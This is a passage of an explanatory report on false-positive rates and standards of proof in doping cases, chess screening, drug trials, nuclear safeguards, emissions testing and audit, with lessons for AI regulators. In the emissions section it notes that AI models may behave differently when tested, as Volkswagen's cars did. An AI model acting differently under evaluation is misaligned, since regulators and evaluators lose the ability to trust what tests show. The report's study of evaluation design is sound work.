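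The anti-doping body can then charge the athlete with using a prohibited substance or method. The Code allows it to prove the charge by any reliable means, including passport data, but it still has to convince the panel to the same standard. The outlier starts the case, but most of the proof comes from the experts' reasons for ruling out other causes. Three experts who read the same profile can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent tests.

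### Veerpalu and the growth hormone limits

The sharpest dispute over a doping test's error rate concerned human growth hormone. The body releases it in around ten pulses a day, and blood levels can vary up to 500-fold, so a high reading is weak evidence of doping. Natural growth hormone is a mixture of several forms, while the manufactured drug contains only one. WADA's test therefore measures the ratio of that form to the natural mixture. It uses two kits with different antibodies, and the ratio must exceed the decision limit on both.

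In 2010, WADA published limits for men of 1.81 on Kit 1 and 1.68 on Kit 2. It claimed the test had a specificity of 99.99%, meaning a false-positive rate of no more than 1 in 10,000.

Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals, gave a blood sample in January 2011. His A sample had ratios of 2.62 on Kit 1 and 3.07 on Kit 2, and his B sample had 2.73 and 2.00. The International Ski Federation banned him for three years, and he appealed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled on the appeal in March 2013, in *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*.

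The two sides first disagreed about who had to prove that the test was reliable. The federation argued that because the laboratory was accredited, Veerpalu had to identify a departure from procedure. The panel held that accreditation created a presumption only that the laboratory had carried out the test properly. The federation still had to prove, to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, that the test and its decision limits were scientifically sound.

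The federation successfully defended the test but not its limits. WADA had derived the limits from a 2009 study of 300 samples, many of which contained too little hormone to use. Ratios tended to be higher among African than Caucasian athletes, so WADA based everyone's limits on the African men's results to protect clean athletes. That left 45 men for Kit 1 and 48 for Kit 2. WADA fitted a lognormal curve, which has a long right tail, to their results and set each limit at the ratio that only one clean man in 10,000 should exceed.

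Forty-five samples provide almost no direct evidence about an event that rare. If none of 45 clean men exceeds a limit, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is still above 6%. WADA would have needed about 30,000 clean samples, with none over the limit, to establish a rate of 0.01% by counting alone. The claim of 99.99% therefore depended on the curve having the right shape far beyond the data.

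Two follow-up studies added more samples, but the lognormal curve did not fit them. WADA switched to a gamma distribution, another lopsided curve, and reported that the new estimates were below the published limits. The panel thought the lognormal curve would have produced significantly higher estimates. WADA's experts had initially told the panel they used the lognormal curve throughout, and corrected this only after a second round of written questions. The panel did not believe they had meant to mislead it.

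WADA had also left out some high ratios it considered suspicious. Removing known dopers from a sample of clean athletes is reasonable, but removing people because their results are high makes high results look rarer than they are. In *Statisticians Introduce Science to International Doping Agency*, Fischer and Berry recall that Berry asked WADA's statistician at the hearing whether he had cut off the distribution's tail and then claimed the tail was small. Fischer and Berry worked for Veerpalu's side, but the panel shared their concern. It could not tell which samples WADA had excluded or why.

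The federation replied that the limits were cautious and, if anything, let dopers escape. It said that more than 10,000 tests had produced only 12 positives. Four of those athletes had admitted using growth hormone, one had medical permission, three had accepted the result without protest, and four cases were still open. This record suggests a low false-positive rate, but it cannot confirm that the rate was as low as WADA claimed. If all four open cases were false positives, the rate would be about 0.04%, four times the claimed maximum.

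The difference between two tiny error rates can decide a case. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 samples come from athletes who use growth hormone, and the test catches ten of them. If the false-positive rate is 0.01%, the test also produces about one false positive, and 91% of positives are correct. If the rate is 0.1%, it produces about ten, and only half of positives are correct. A panel could be comfortably satisfied by the test alone at the first rate but not at the second.

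The panel overturned the ban but said that many factors tended to indicate that Veerpalu had taken growth hormone, according to CTV News' *Olympic ski champion Andrus Veerpalu wins appeal on doping ban*. The panel may therefore have cleared a violator because WADA could not document how it had set its threshold.

### Lallukka and the better evidence

Juha Lallukka, a Finnish cross-country skier, tested positive in September 2011, with ratios mostly higher than Veerpalu's. His A sample had ratios of 3.74 on Kit 1 and 2.82 on Kit 2, and his B sample had 3.44 and 2.65. The Finnish anti-doping agency's supervisory board waited for the Veerpalu award and then cleared him in June 2013, because the agency had not shown that correct limits would be below his ratios. By then he had spent about 20 months under provisional suspension. The agency appealed with a new statistical study, but Finland's sports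 arbitration board rejected the study as insufficient because other scientists had not yet examined it.

WADA appealed in turn and won. By the time the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014), two teams of statisticians, in Montreal and Paris, had analysed 21,943 results from routine testing, and a peer-reviewed journal had accepted their paper. The teams stated which results they had left out and why. They removed only the results of athletes who had admitted doping or accepted a sanction, and kept those of three men who were still contesting positive tests, however extreme their ratios. Some of those men may have doped, so keeping their results would tend to raise the limits and protect clean athletes.

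The decision limit for men stayed at 1.81 on Kit 1 and rose from 1.68 to 1.87 on Kit 2. The panel was comfortably satisfied that the new limits were reliable. Lallukka then had to show what could have caused a false positive, but he offered no evidence. A retest in August 2012 gave a ratio of 1.86 on Kit 1, half his earlier value, and he did not explain the drop. He also argued that applying the 2014 limits to a 2011 sample was retroactive punishment. The panel disagreed because decision limits are evidence of the offence and do not define it.

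The evidence changed more than the law did between the two rulings. The anti-doping side had to prove both times that its decision limits were sound, and it succeeded only once it had a large sample and a documented method. Even then, some of the claimed accuracy came from fitting a curve to the data, because counting alone could not show that the false-positive rate was below about 0.06% with the study's 5,092 results from men on Kit 2. But a curve fitted to thousands of results is much more trustworthy than one fitted to 48, and Lallukka's ratios were far above the limits.

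In an intervening case, another panel had already upheld a charge against Patrick Sinkewitz, a German cyclist, because his ratios were so far above the limits that doubts about their exact values could not help him. The panel distinguished Veerpalu's case as borderline. That distinction is hard to reconcile with the Veerpalu award, in which the panel objected mainly to how WADA had calculated the limits. The Asser International Sports Law Blog called the court's approach to the limits "rather erratic". Veerpalu's lowest Kit 2 ratio, 2.00, was above the revised limit of 1.87, so he would have tested positive under the better-supported limits too.

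WADA has since made such challenges harder. The rules in both cases presumed only that accredited laboratories followed their procedures. The 2027 Code also presumes that a decision limit is scientifically valid if WADA approved it after consulting the relevant scientists or if it has been through peer review. To rebut this, an athlete has to notify WADA first, and WADA can join the case. The change spares panels from hearing the same statistical dispute in every case, but consultation is a weak test, which WADA could perhaps have met in 2010 with the limits that failed in the Veerpalu case.

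### The dispute over undisclosed error rates

Donald Berry, the biostatistician who advised Veerpalu's lawyers, had made the general criticism in *Nature* in 2008. He used the case of Floyd Landis, an American cyclist who lost his 2006 Tour de France title after a positive testosterone test. Berry argued that nobody could judge such a result without knowing the test's false-positive rate, which required experiments on people whose doping status the researchers already knew. He added that Landis had given several samples during the race, each another chance for a false positive. Landis admitted doping in 2010, but one correct verdict doesn't show how often the test is wrong.

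Later critics have said much the same. The chemometrician Klaas Faber told Whitworth and van Geel in 2013 that there was "not a single test" for which anyone knew the risk of both false positives and false negatives. Nissen-Meyer, Skotland and Boye's *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* (2022) focuses on the many substances without a decision limit. A laboratory can report these at any concentration it can reliably detect, so a sensitive laboratory may report an athlete whom a less sensitive one would clear.

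Nissen-Meyer and colleagues describe how Adam Seroczynski, a Polish canoeist, tested positive for the drug clenbuterol at the 2008 Beijing Olympics. His urine contained less than 0.4 nanograms per millilitre, and he blamed contaminated meat. The International Olympic Committee replied that any amount was a violation and that no other athlete at the Games had tested positive. But laboratories had also found traces in other athletes, including Jamaican sprinters. The committee took no action against them and later explained that their levels, all below 1 nanogram per millilitre, were consistent with contaminated meat. If these figures are right, the committee reached opposite decisions on similar results, which a published decision limit would have made much harder.

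In the Veerpalu case, the federation, supported by WADA's experts, answered that it would be unethical to give elite athletes growth hormone just to measure how well the test detects it. It also argued that new tests have to start with small samples to keep up with new drugs, and that generous limits protect athletes in the meantime. According to Fischer and Berry, WADA also worries that publishing too much detail would help athletes evade the tests.

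The ethical argument explains why the detection rate among elite athletes is hard to measure, but it doesn't excuse poor evidence on false positives, because measuring those requires only clean samples. It also doesn't rule out all experiments on users. The developers of the growth hormone test had already injected 20 recreational athletes with the hormone, although Fischer and Berry note that the developers published only percentage changes in the ratio. Secrecy has some value when athletes are trying to beat the test, but WADA could have documented how it chose its growth hormone limits, including the excluded samples, as the 2014 study did, without telling anyone how to evade them.

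The critics don't claim that the system mainly catches innocent people. Nissen-Meyer and colleagues cite survey research that puts the share of dopers in elite sport at 30% or more, and they note that testing catches few of them. If that is right, missed violations far outnumber false accusations. A high rate of doping also makes a positive test more credible as evidence that the substance is present, but it doesn't help a panel tell cheating from contaminated food.

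Testing is only one way to catch dopers. *The Anti-Doping Dilemma* (Patel, Haberlin-Chambers and Brecker, 2026) describes a WADA investigation that used data recovered from the former Moscow laboratory. It led to 302 sanctions against 291 athletes, many of whom had evaded ordinary testing.

### Chess and the problem of screening many players

Chess programs can be much stronger than any human, and a player who secretly consults one may leave no evidence except unusually good moves. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, has used a statistical method developed by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, to look for such players.

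The method uses a player's rating to predict how often the player should choose the same move as the program. It then expresses the gap between the actual and predicted number as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above expectation:

z = (observed matches − expected matches) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a player is expected to match the program on 100 of 200 moves. If the moves were independent, the standard deviation would be about 7 moves. A player who matched 121 moves would then have a z-score of about 3, and one who matched 135 would have a z-score of about 5.

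An honest player would reach a score of 3 only about once in 740 performances, but a federation that screens a great many performances will often see honest players reach it. The table assumes 100,000 honest performances and 100 by cheats, whose scores follow a bell curve centred on 3. The scores are illustrative, not FIDE's thresholds.

| Score required | Honest performances flagged (of 100,000) | Cheating performances flagged (of 100) | Share of flags that are right |
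|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,275 | 84 | 4% |
| 3 | 135 | 50 | 27% |
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2 | 99% |

Officials therefore need an extreme score to convict someone on statistics alone, even though such a rule misses nearly all the cheats in this example. A lower score can still help them decide whom to watch, and it can support other evidence, such as a phone found in a player's pocket. If officials had picked out the player because of the phone before seeing the score, the other 100,000 performances would matter less, and a score of 3 would be strong evidence.

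Such scores have the same weakness as in the growth hormone case. A probability of less than one in a million comes from the bell curve, and nobody can check it against a million honest players in the same situation. An error in the expected number of matches matters more. Young players often improve faster than their ratings, so a model that relies on ratings predicts too few matches for them. If the expected number in the example should have been 114 instead of 100, the player with 135 matches would have a score of about 3, not 5. A strict threshold therefore protects players much less from a biased prediction than from chance.

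### What carries over to AI developers

Strict liability suits requirements on a model's behaviour. If a rule forbids a model from giving usable instructions for a weapon, the regulator only has to prove that the model gave them, not that anyone at the company intended it. Fault can then affect the penalty, as in sport. Strict liability doesn't suit a charge that a company misled its auditor, because that charge depends on what people knew.

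The Veerpalu case also seems directly relevant. A regulator that sanctions developers for scoring above a threshold should expect them to ask where the threshold came from. To be able to answer, the regulator should choose the statistical method in advance, record every excluded result with a reason, and let independent experts check the calculation. Otherwise a company that broke the rules could escape sanction because the regulator can't defend its threshold.

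Anti-doping bodies and chess federations need extremely low false-positive rates partly because they test so many people. An AI regulator would test only a few frontier developers. If it ran one test on each of five compliant developers twice a year, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about one false flag a decade, though in practice it would probably run many tests on each model, which would raise that number. Having so few developers also means the regulator can't learn what is normal by testing thousands of compliant ones. WADA struggled to defend limits based on 45 men, and an AI regulator would have far fewer companies than that.

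Something like the biological passport could help a little, because the regulator could compare each model with its developer's earlier ones. But an athlete's body changes slowly, while a new model may differ sharply from the last for legitimate reasons, so an unexpected change would justify little more than a closer look.

Detection rates are easier to measure in AI than in sport. WADA's side considered it unethical to dope elite athletes for research, but researchers can deliberately train a model to break a rule and see whether the test catches it. If they do this in a secure setting with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous behaviour, nobody gets hurt. The results would show how well the test detects violations of that kind, though real ones may be harder to catch.

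Errors also have different consequences in sport and AI. A ban of several years can end an athlete's career, and Patel and colleagues report that athletes describe isolation and a loss of identity afterwards. A company whose release is delayed by a month loses money and perhaps its lead, but it can usually still release the model. A doper who goes unpunished mostly harms competitors, whereas a dangerous model could harm people outside the industry. These differences support a lower standard of proof for a short delay than for a long ban. The case for a lower standard is weaker for a large fine or a permanent prohibition, and even a temporary measure can last a long time, as Lallukka's suspension did.

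An anti-doping officer can take another sample from an athlete, but not from the same moment. The growth hormone test works only for about 72 hours after an injection, so a clean sample a week later proves little. The B sample exists because the original evidence is limited and perishable. An auditor, by contrast, can put new questions to a model for as long as the developer keeps the exact version and its filters and tools. A different laboratory can also test the model with a different method, which would address Kootstra's complaint about the B sample.

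A regulator should therefore require developers to preserve the tested version, much as an anti-doping laboratory stores the second bottle of an athlete's sample. If the developer has replaced that version, testing the new one may not show what the old one did. Rerunning a model also cannot show whether staff ignored a warning before its release, just as a drug test taken a week late may not show what an athlete took.

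## Error limits in medicine, nuclear inspection, measurement and accounting

Inspectors and regulators in several older fields have also set limits on how often their tests may be wrong. These limits are hard to compare because a "positive" result means different things in different fields. A positive drug trial helps a company sell its product, whereas a positive result in a nuclear inspection suggests that material is missing. The important differences are which mistake each limit controls and what happens to the inspected party afterwards.

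### Drug approval

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The company carries the burden of proof, and the null hypothesis is that the drug has no effect. A false positive can therefore put a useless drug on the market. The equivalent mistake in an AI audit is missing a violation, not making a false accusation.

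FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft that does not bind the agency, gives the common limit on false positives as 2.5% per trial. Statisticians often call this a two-sided level of 5%, because a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help and a 2.5% chance of appearing to harm. The 5% level is a convention, which the British statistician Ronald Fisher recommended in 1925 because it was convenient.

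The other error is failing to recognise a drug that works. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), an international guideline that the FDA has adopted, puts the conventional rate at 10% to 20% and notes that companies have an interest in keeping it low. Companies can lower it by enrolling more patients, so the regulator can concentrate on false positives.

For decades, the FDA normally expected two successful trials. A drug that does not work has a 2.5% chance of succeeding in each trial, so if the errors in the two trials are independent, it has only a 0.06% chance of succeeding in both. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) describes this as a drop from 250 false positives per 10,000 useless drugs with one trial to 6 with two. But a drug that works must also succeed twice, and if it has a 90% chance in each trial, it has an 81%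 chance of succeeding in both.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 invented drugs.

| Share of drugs that work | Successful trials required | Working drugs that succeed | Useless drugs that succeed | Share of successes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One | 450 of 500 | 12.5 of 500 | 2.7% |
| 50% | Two | 405 of 500 | 0.3 of 500 | 0.1% |
| 10% | One | 90 of 100 | 22.5 of 900 | 20% |
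| 10% | Two | 81 of 100 | 0.6 of 900 | 0.7% |

In February 2026, Prasad and Makary, then two of the FDA's most senior officials, announced that the agency would by default require one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as research on how the drug works or results from a related disease. They argued that two trials made more sense when companies tested substances with little reason to expect an effect, as in the bottom half of the table. Companies now usually know much more about a drug before its final trial. A second trial may take years, and Prasad and Makary cite estimates that a single trial costs $30 million to $150 million.

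The argument is reasonable if the confirmatory evidence is strong enough. In the table, a successful trial has a likelihood ratio of 36 (90% divided by 2.5%), so confirmatory evidence would need the same ratio to fully replace a second trial. That ratio is hard to calculate for evidence such as a laboratory finding about a drug's mechanism.

The new default partly formalises what the FDA was already doing. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals most often rested on one study, and worried that the evidence had become weaker. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior FDA officials also raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Prasad and Makary have since left their posts, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis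 on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*, but the agency kept the one-trial route in its June draft.

In that draft, FDA staff also say that 2.5% may be too lenient for a single trial if there was little reason to expect the drug to work, which is the problem in the third row of the table. They add that a more lenient limit may be acceptable for a life-threatening disease with no good treatment, because rejecting a useful drug would then do more harm.

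If chance were the only source of error, one trial with twice as many patients would be better than two trials, because it would detect about 91% of effective drugs instead of 81% at the same false-positive rate of 0.06%. A second trial is mainly useful if it differs from the first. The FDA warns that identical trials may share a bias, and Prasad and Makary point out that even four studies can mislead if they all compare the drug with an outdated treatment.

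In January 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine earlier evidence with a trial's results to estimate how likely the drug is to work. A company can calibrate such an analysis so that a trial of an ineffective drug succeeds no more than 2.5% of the time. If the FDA agrees, the company can instead define success as a high enough probability that the drug's benefit exceeds a stated minimum. In *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the law firm Hogan Lovells calls the draft the agency's clearest endorsement of these methods so far.

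A company running a Bayesian trial could start from an optimistic estimate. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a short summary of the agency's draft, advises companies to specify and justify their starting assumptions in the trial's protocol. An AI regulator that used a base rate to judge developers would also need to specify and justify it beforehand, since it could otherwise choose the rate after seeing the result.

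Before approving a drug that has succeeded in a trial, the FDA must also conclude that the drug is safe for its intended use and that its benefits outweigh its risks. It may require further studies after approval. If the trial fails, the company cannot yet sell the drug for that use, but nobody accuses it of wrongdoing.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. At plants that handle material in bulk, such as powders or liquids, the operator periodically calculates how much is missing from the books, known as "material unaccounted for":

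material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The figure is rarely zero, even when a plant's operators are honest, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore investigate only if it exceeds a threshold.

According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the false-alarm probability is usually kept to 5% or less to limit the number of discrepancies that inspectors have to investigate. The traditional goal is a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb (8 kg for plutonium). Inspectors have planned for lower detection rates, such as 50% or 20%, for material that is less useful for weapons.

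The detection goal determines how much inspectors have to check. Suppose a store holds N sealed containers, and a thief would have to empty d of them to obtain a significant quantity. If inspectors accept a probability β of missing the theft, they need to open about

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

containers chosen at random. In a store with 200 containers of 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief would have to empty four. Inspectors would need to open about 88 for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container, 32 for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance.

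At a large bulk plant, inspectors may be unable to meet both error limits with measurements alone. The IAEA expects a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, to measure its plutonium with a standard uncertainty of about 1%. For a plant that handles 7,200 kg of plutonium a year and calculates its balance annually, that uncertainty is 72 kg. To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors would have to set the alarm threshold at about 118 kg. A loss of 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb, would then trigger an alarm only about 6% of the time. For a 95% chance of detection, about 237 kg would have to be missing, roughly 30 times that amount.

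Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, and they calculate the balance more often. An AI regulator could also write a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate into its rules, but it could not meet those limits without good enough tests.

An alarm starts an investigation because ordinary errors can produce very large discrepancies. In 2003, Japanese officials disclosed that the plutonium accounts of the Tokai reprocessing plant had a gap of 206 kg, enough for 25 bombs, which had built up over about 25 years. They later cut it to 59 kg, tracing much of the difference to waste and radioactive decay. If the IAEA had treated the original gap as proof of diversion, it would have accused Japan of taking all 206 kg.

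Inspectors first recheck the records, repeat measurements and ask the operator for an explanation. If the doubt remains, it can count against the country. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board may report a country to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The board does not need proof that nuclear material was diverted.

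In 1992, the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Inspectors asked to visit two sites that might explain the difference, but North Korea refused, so they could not resolve it. In April 1993, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement with the agency and reported it to the Security Council.

### Guard bands in measurement

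Laboratories face the same choice whenever a measurement falls close to a legal limit. *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (2012), an international guide also known as JCGM 106, defines consumer's risk as the chance of accepting an item that breaks the limit and producer's risk as the chance of rejecting one that meets it.

A laboratory can reduce either risk by using a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the measured value at which it accepts or rejects an item. WADA's decision limits use this margin to protect athletes, though placing it on the other side of the limit protects the public.

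An example in JCGM 106 concerns a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar device with a standard uncertainty of 2%. The police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they impose a fine. On a bell curve, this requires a margin of 3.09 standard uncertainties, so the lowest reading that justifies a fine is

100 ÷ (1 − 3.09 × 0.02) ≈ 107 km/h

The calculation assumes that the police had no idea of the driver's speed before the measurement.

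Now suppose, as an invented counterpart, that a lorry manufacturer has to prove with the same device that its speed limiter keeps vehicles below 100 km/h. If the regulator also wants to be 99.9% sure, the highest acceptable reading is

100 ÷ (1 + 3.09 × 0.02) ≈ 94 km/h

A reading of 103 km/h would be too low for the fine and too high for the approval. Both guard bands are reasonable because each makes the party with the burden of proof bear the uncertainty.

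With this margin, a driver travelling at exactly 100 km/h would almost never get a fine, compared with a 50% chance if the police fined everyone with a reading above 100. But a driver at 105 km/h would escape a fine about 83% of the time. A more accurate device would allow a narrower margin, so that fewer speeding drivers would escape without more drivers being fined wrongly.

ILAC-G8 (2019), the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation's guidance on decision rules, lists several margins, or guard bands, that laboratories can use. With no guard band, the risk of accepting an item that breaks the limit can approach 50%. A guard band of two standard uncertainties keeps that risk below 2.5%. Laboratories can also report a "conditional pass" or "conditional fail" when a result is too close to the limit for a clear verdict, an option that would suit many AI evaluations.

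A guard band protects only against uncertainty the laboratory knows about. If the radar device read 10% too high, a driver at 98 km/h would register almost 108 km/h and get a fine. AI auditors can calculate the uncertainty from sampling a few hundred prompts, but their prompts may also be unrepresentative. A margin based only on the sampling error would then be too small.

### Vehicle emissions

Car manufacturers must show that a new model meets emission limits before they can sell it. Cars may pollute more as they age, so authorities also require tests of vehicles already on the road. A long-used plan for these tests, in UN Regulation No. 83, starts with three cars of the same model. Depending on how many exceed the limit, the model passes, fails or needs another car tested, up to 20 in total.

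| Cars tested so far | Model passes if the number over the limit is at most | Model fails if the number over the limit is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Not possible |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 15 | 7 | 11 |
| 20 | 11 | 12 |

If three of the first five cars exceed the limit, for example, the tester tries a sixth. This saves effort because the tester gathers more evidence only when the result is unclear. The plan's designers calculated its error rates for the whole sequence of tests, not for each check of the results.

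Those rates favor manufacturers. A model has an official 5% chance of failing when 40% of its cars exceed the limit (the producer's risk), and a 15% chance of passing when 75% of them do (the consumer's risk). The plan can therefore identify a model with a widespread problem, but it will usually pass one in which a large minority of cars pollute too much.

A manufacturer that fails the test has to propose a remedy, which may include recalling the cars. This costs more than an extra measurement at a nuclear plant, but by then the tester has had several chances to collect more evidence.

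None of these error rates protected the public from Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that detected the official laboratory test. The software reduced nitrogen oxide emissions during the test and allowed much higher emissions on the road, so testing more cars in the laboratory would have produced more passes. Fitsilis (2019), in *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms*, includes the affair among eight case studies of how authorities and courts have regulated algorithms.

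Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting three diesel cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was generally within the limit on the road, which made it harder to blame the instruments or the driving conditions.

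Even such a large discrepancy did not lead directly to a sanction. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but Californian regulators tested the repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. American regulators then withheld approval for the company's 2016 diesel models. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to using a "defeat device", and it later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Withholding approval put pressure on the company to explain the results before the regulators had proved what the software did.

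The European Union began requiring road tests for new car models in 2017. Road test results vary more than laboratory results because of traffic, weather and the portable instruments, so regulators gave manufacturers a margin. At first, cars could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, or 168 mg per kilometre for a diesel car with a limit of 80 mg. Regulators later reduced the factor to 1.43, or about 114 mg, and then to 1.1, or 88 mg, for newer models.

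Regulators allowed the 2.1 factor partly to give manufacturers time to adapt, and justified the later margins by the uncertainty of the instruments. The first road tests were useful despite this leniency, because a car that emitted 15 times the limit would still have failed. A rough test under realistic conditions can therefore catch cheating that a precise laboratory test misses. AI models may also behave differently when tested, so a regulator has reason to examine how they behave in ordinary use.

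### Financial audit

An auditor of a company's accounts gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain any material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. Before the auditor can give a clean opinion, international auditing standards require "reasonable assurance", which they define as a high but not absolute level, without attaching a percentage. Assurance cannot be absolute because auditors cannot check every transaction and the people who prepared the accounts may have hidden something.

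Auditors plan their work with the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the auditor still approves them. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement arises, and control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

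Suppose an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, a common figure in textbook examples. If the inherent risk is 80% and the control risk is 50%, there is a 40% chance of a misstatement before the auditor begins testing. The auditor can then accept a detection risk of 12.5%, because 40% × 12.5% is 5%. If the inherent risk and control risk were both 100%, the detection risk could be no more than 5%.

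A lower detection risk requires a larger sample. If an auditor draws individual dollars at random from accounts worth $100 million and wants to detect a $5 million misstatement, a detection risk of 12.5% requires a sample of 41 dollars, and a risk of 5% requires 59. These figures assume that each misstated dollar is completely wrong and that the auditor recognises every one in the sample.

With an audit risk of 5%, more than 5% of clean opinions can be wrong. In the example, 40 of every 100 companies have a misstatement and the auditor misses five of them. If the auditor also approves the 60 sets of accurate accounts, five of the 65 clean opinions are wrong, or nearly 8%. The model also depends on the auditor's estimates of the other risks, so an auditor who trusts a company's controls too much will do too little testing.

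The definition of audit risk leaves out the opposite mistake, in which an auditor reports that accurate accounts contain a material misstatement. The international standards describe this risk as ordinarily insignificant. When a sample wrongly suggests an error, the auditor usually does more work and finds that the accounts are right. This wastes time and money, but the company can produce documents and explain its figures before the auditor publishes anything.

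If the problem is real, the auditor asks the company to correct it. If the company refuses to correct a material misstatement, the auditor issues a qualified or adverse opinion, warning investors that part or all of the accounts are unreliable. An auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence may also qualify the opinion or decline to give one, so a company cannot get a clean opinion by withholding its records.

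Auditors do not always do enough work to justify the assurance they give. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors of companies listed in the United States, estimated that in about 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion. The board selects many audits because they look risky, and insufficient evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that audits achieve their planned error rates. An AI regulator that accepts reports from private evaluators would also need to inspect some of their work.

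### Where false alarms are tolerated

The table brings together the official limits and the figures used for illustration.

| Field | Starting presumption | Error limits | Next step after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | The drug does not work | 2.5% false positives per trial; usually 10% to 20% of working drugs missed | After a successful trial, the FDA weighs safety and benefits |
| Nuclear safeguards | No material is missing, but the country must help resolve doubts | Usually at most 5% false alarms; traditional goal of 90% to 95% detection | Inspectors recheck records, measure again and seek an explanation |
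| Measurement | Depends on who has the burden of proof | Often 2.5% or 5%; 0.1% in the speeding example | The laboratory reports a pass, a fail or an unclear result |
| Cars in service | The model complies | 5% producer's risk and 15% consumer's risk, at the stated shares of polluting cars | The tester tries more cars; a failure requires a remedy |
| Financial audit | The auditor needs evidence before approving the accounts | No official figure; often 5% audit risk in examples | The auditor tests further and asks for corrections |

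The figures partly support the idea that inspectors tolerate more false alarms when a flag has minor consequences and leads to another look. The IAEA accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 5% because inspectors can investigate each alarm, whereas the police in the speeding example allow only 0.1% because a reading leads directly to a fine. The pattern is the same in sport, where flags in the biological passport have a false-alarm rate of 1% and the growth hormone test has a claimed rate of 0.01%.

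Drug approval does not test this idea, because a false positive benefits the company. Vehicle testing fits the idea less well, since a 5% producer's risk seems high when failure can lead to a recall. However, that risk applies to a model in which 40% of cars already exceed the limit. If only 20% did, the model would fail less than once in 1,000 tests. Fields in which mistakes have very different consequences also often use 5%, which suggests that habit, as well as the consequences of mistakes, has shaped the limits.

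## Setting a threshold from the costs of each error

A regulator can set its threshold based on the harm each error does, rather than adopting 5% out of habit. Legal scholars have applied this method to courts for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces it to papers by John Kaplan in 1968 and Alan Cullison in 1969.

### Deriving the rule

Let C_false be the cost of a false accusation and C_miss the cost of a missed violation, each compared with making the right decision in the same case. After weighing all the evidence, the regulator believes there is a probability p that the developer is in violation. If it accuses the developer, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because the accusation does this harm only if the developer complied. If it clears the developer, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Accusing is the cheaper choice when

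p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%, which is the balance of probabilities. Only the ratio of the costs matters. Louis Kaplow points out in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that multiplying the stakes on both sides by the same number leaves the balance unchanged. High stakes are therefore a reason for a stricter or looser standard only if they are higher for one error than for the other.

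To find out how strong the evidence has to be, the regulator also needs the base rate, b. The odds of a violation after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the rule becomes

likelihood ratio > (C_false ÷ C_miss) × (1 − b) ÷ b

In the invented example, 190 developers comply and 10 do not, so the last fraction is 19. The table shows the required ratio for four pairs of costs. It also gives the total cost of three simple policies, counting the less costly error as one unit.

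| Cost of a false accusation : cost of a miss | Required probability | Required likelihood ratio | Total cost of accusing nobody | Total cost of accusing the 27 flagged | Total cost of accusing all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 1 | 91% | 190 | 10 | 192 | 1,900 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 19 | 10 | 21 | 190 |
| 1 : 10 | 9% | 1.9 | 100 | 39 | 190 |
| 1 : 100 | 1% | 0.19 | 1,000 | 219 | 190 |

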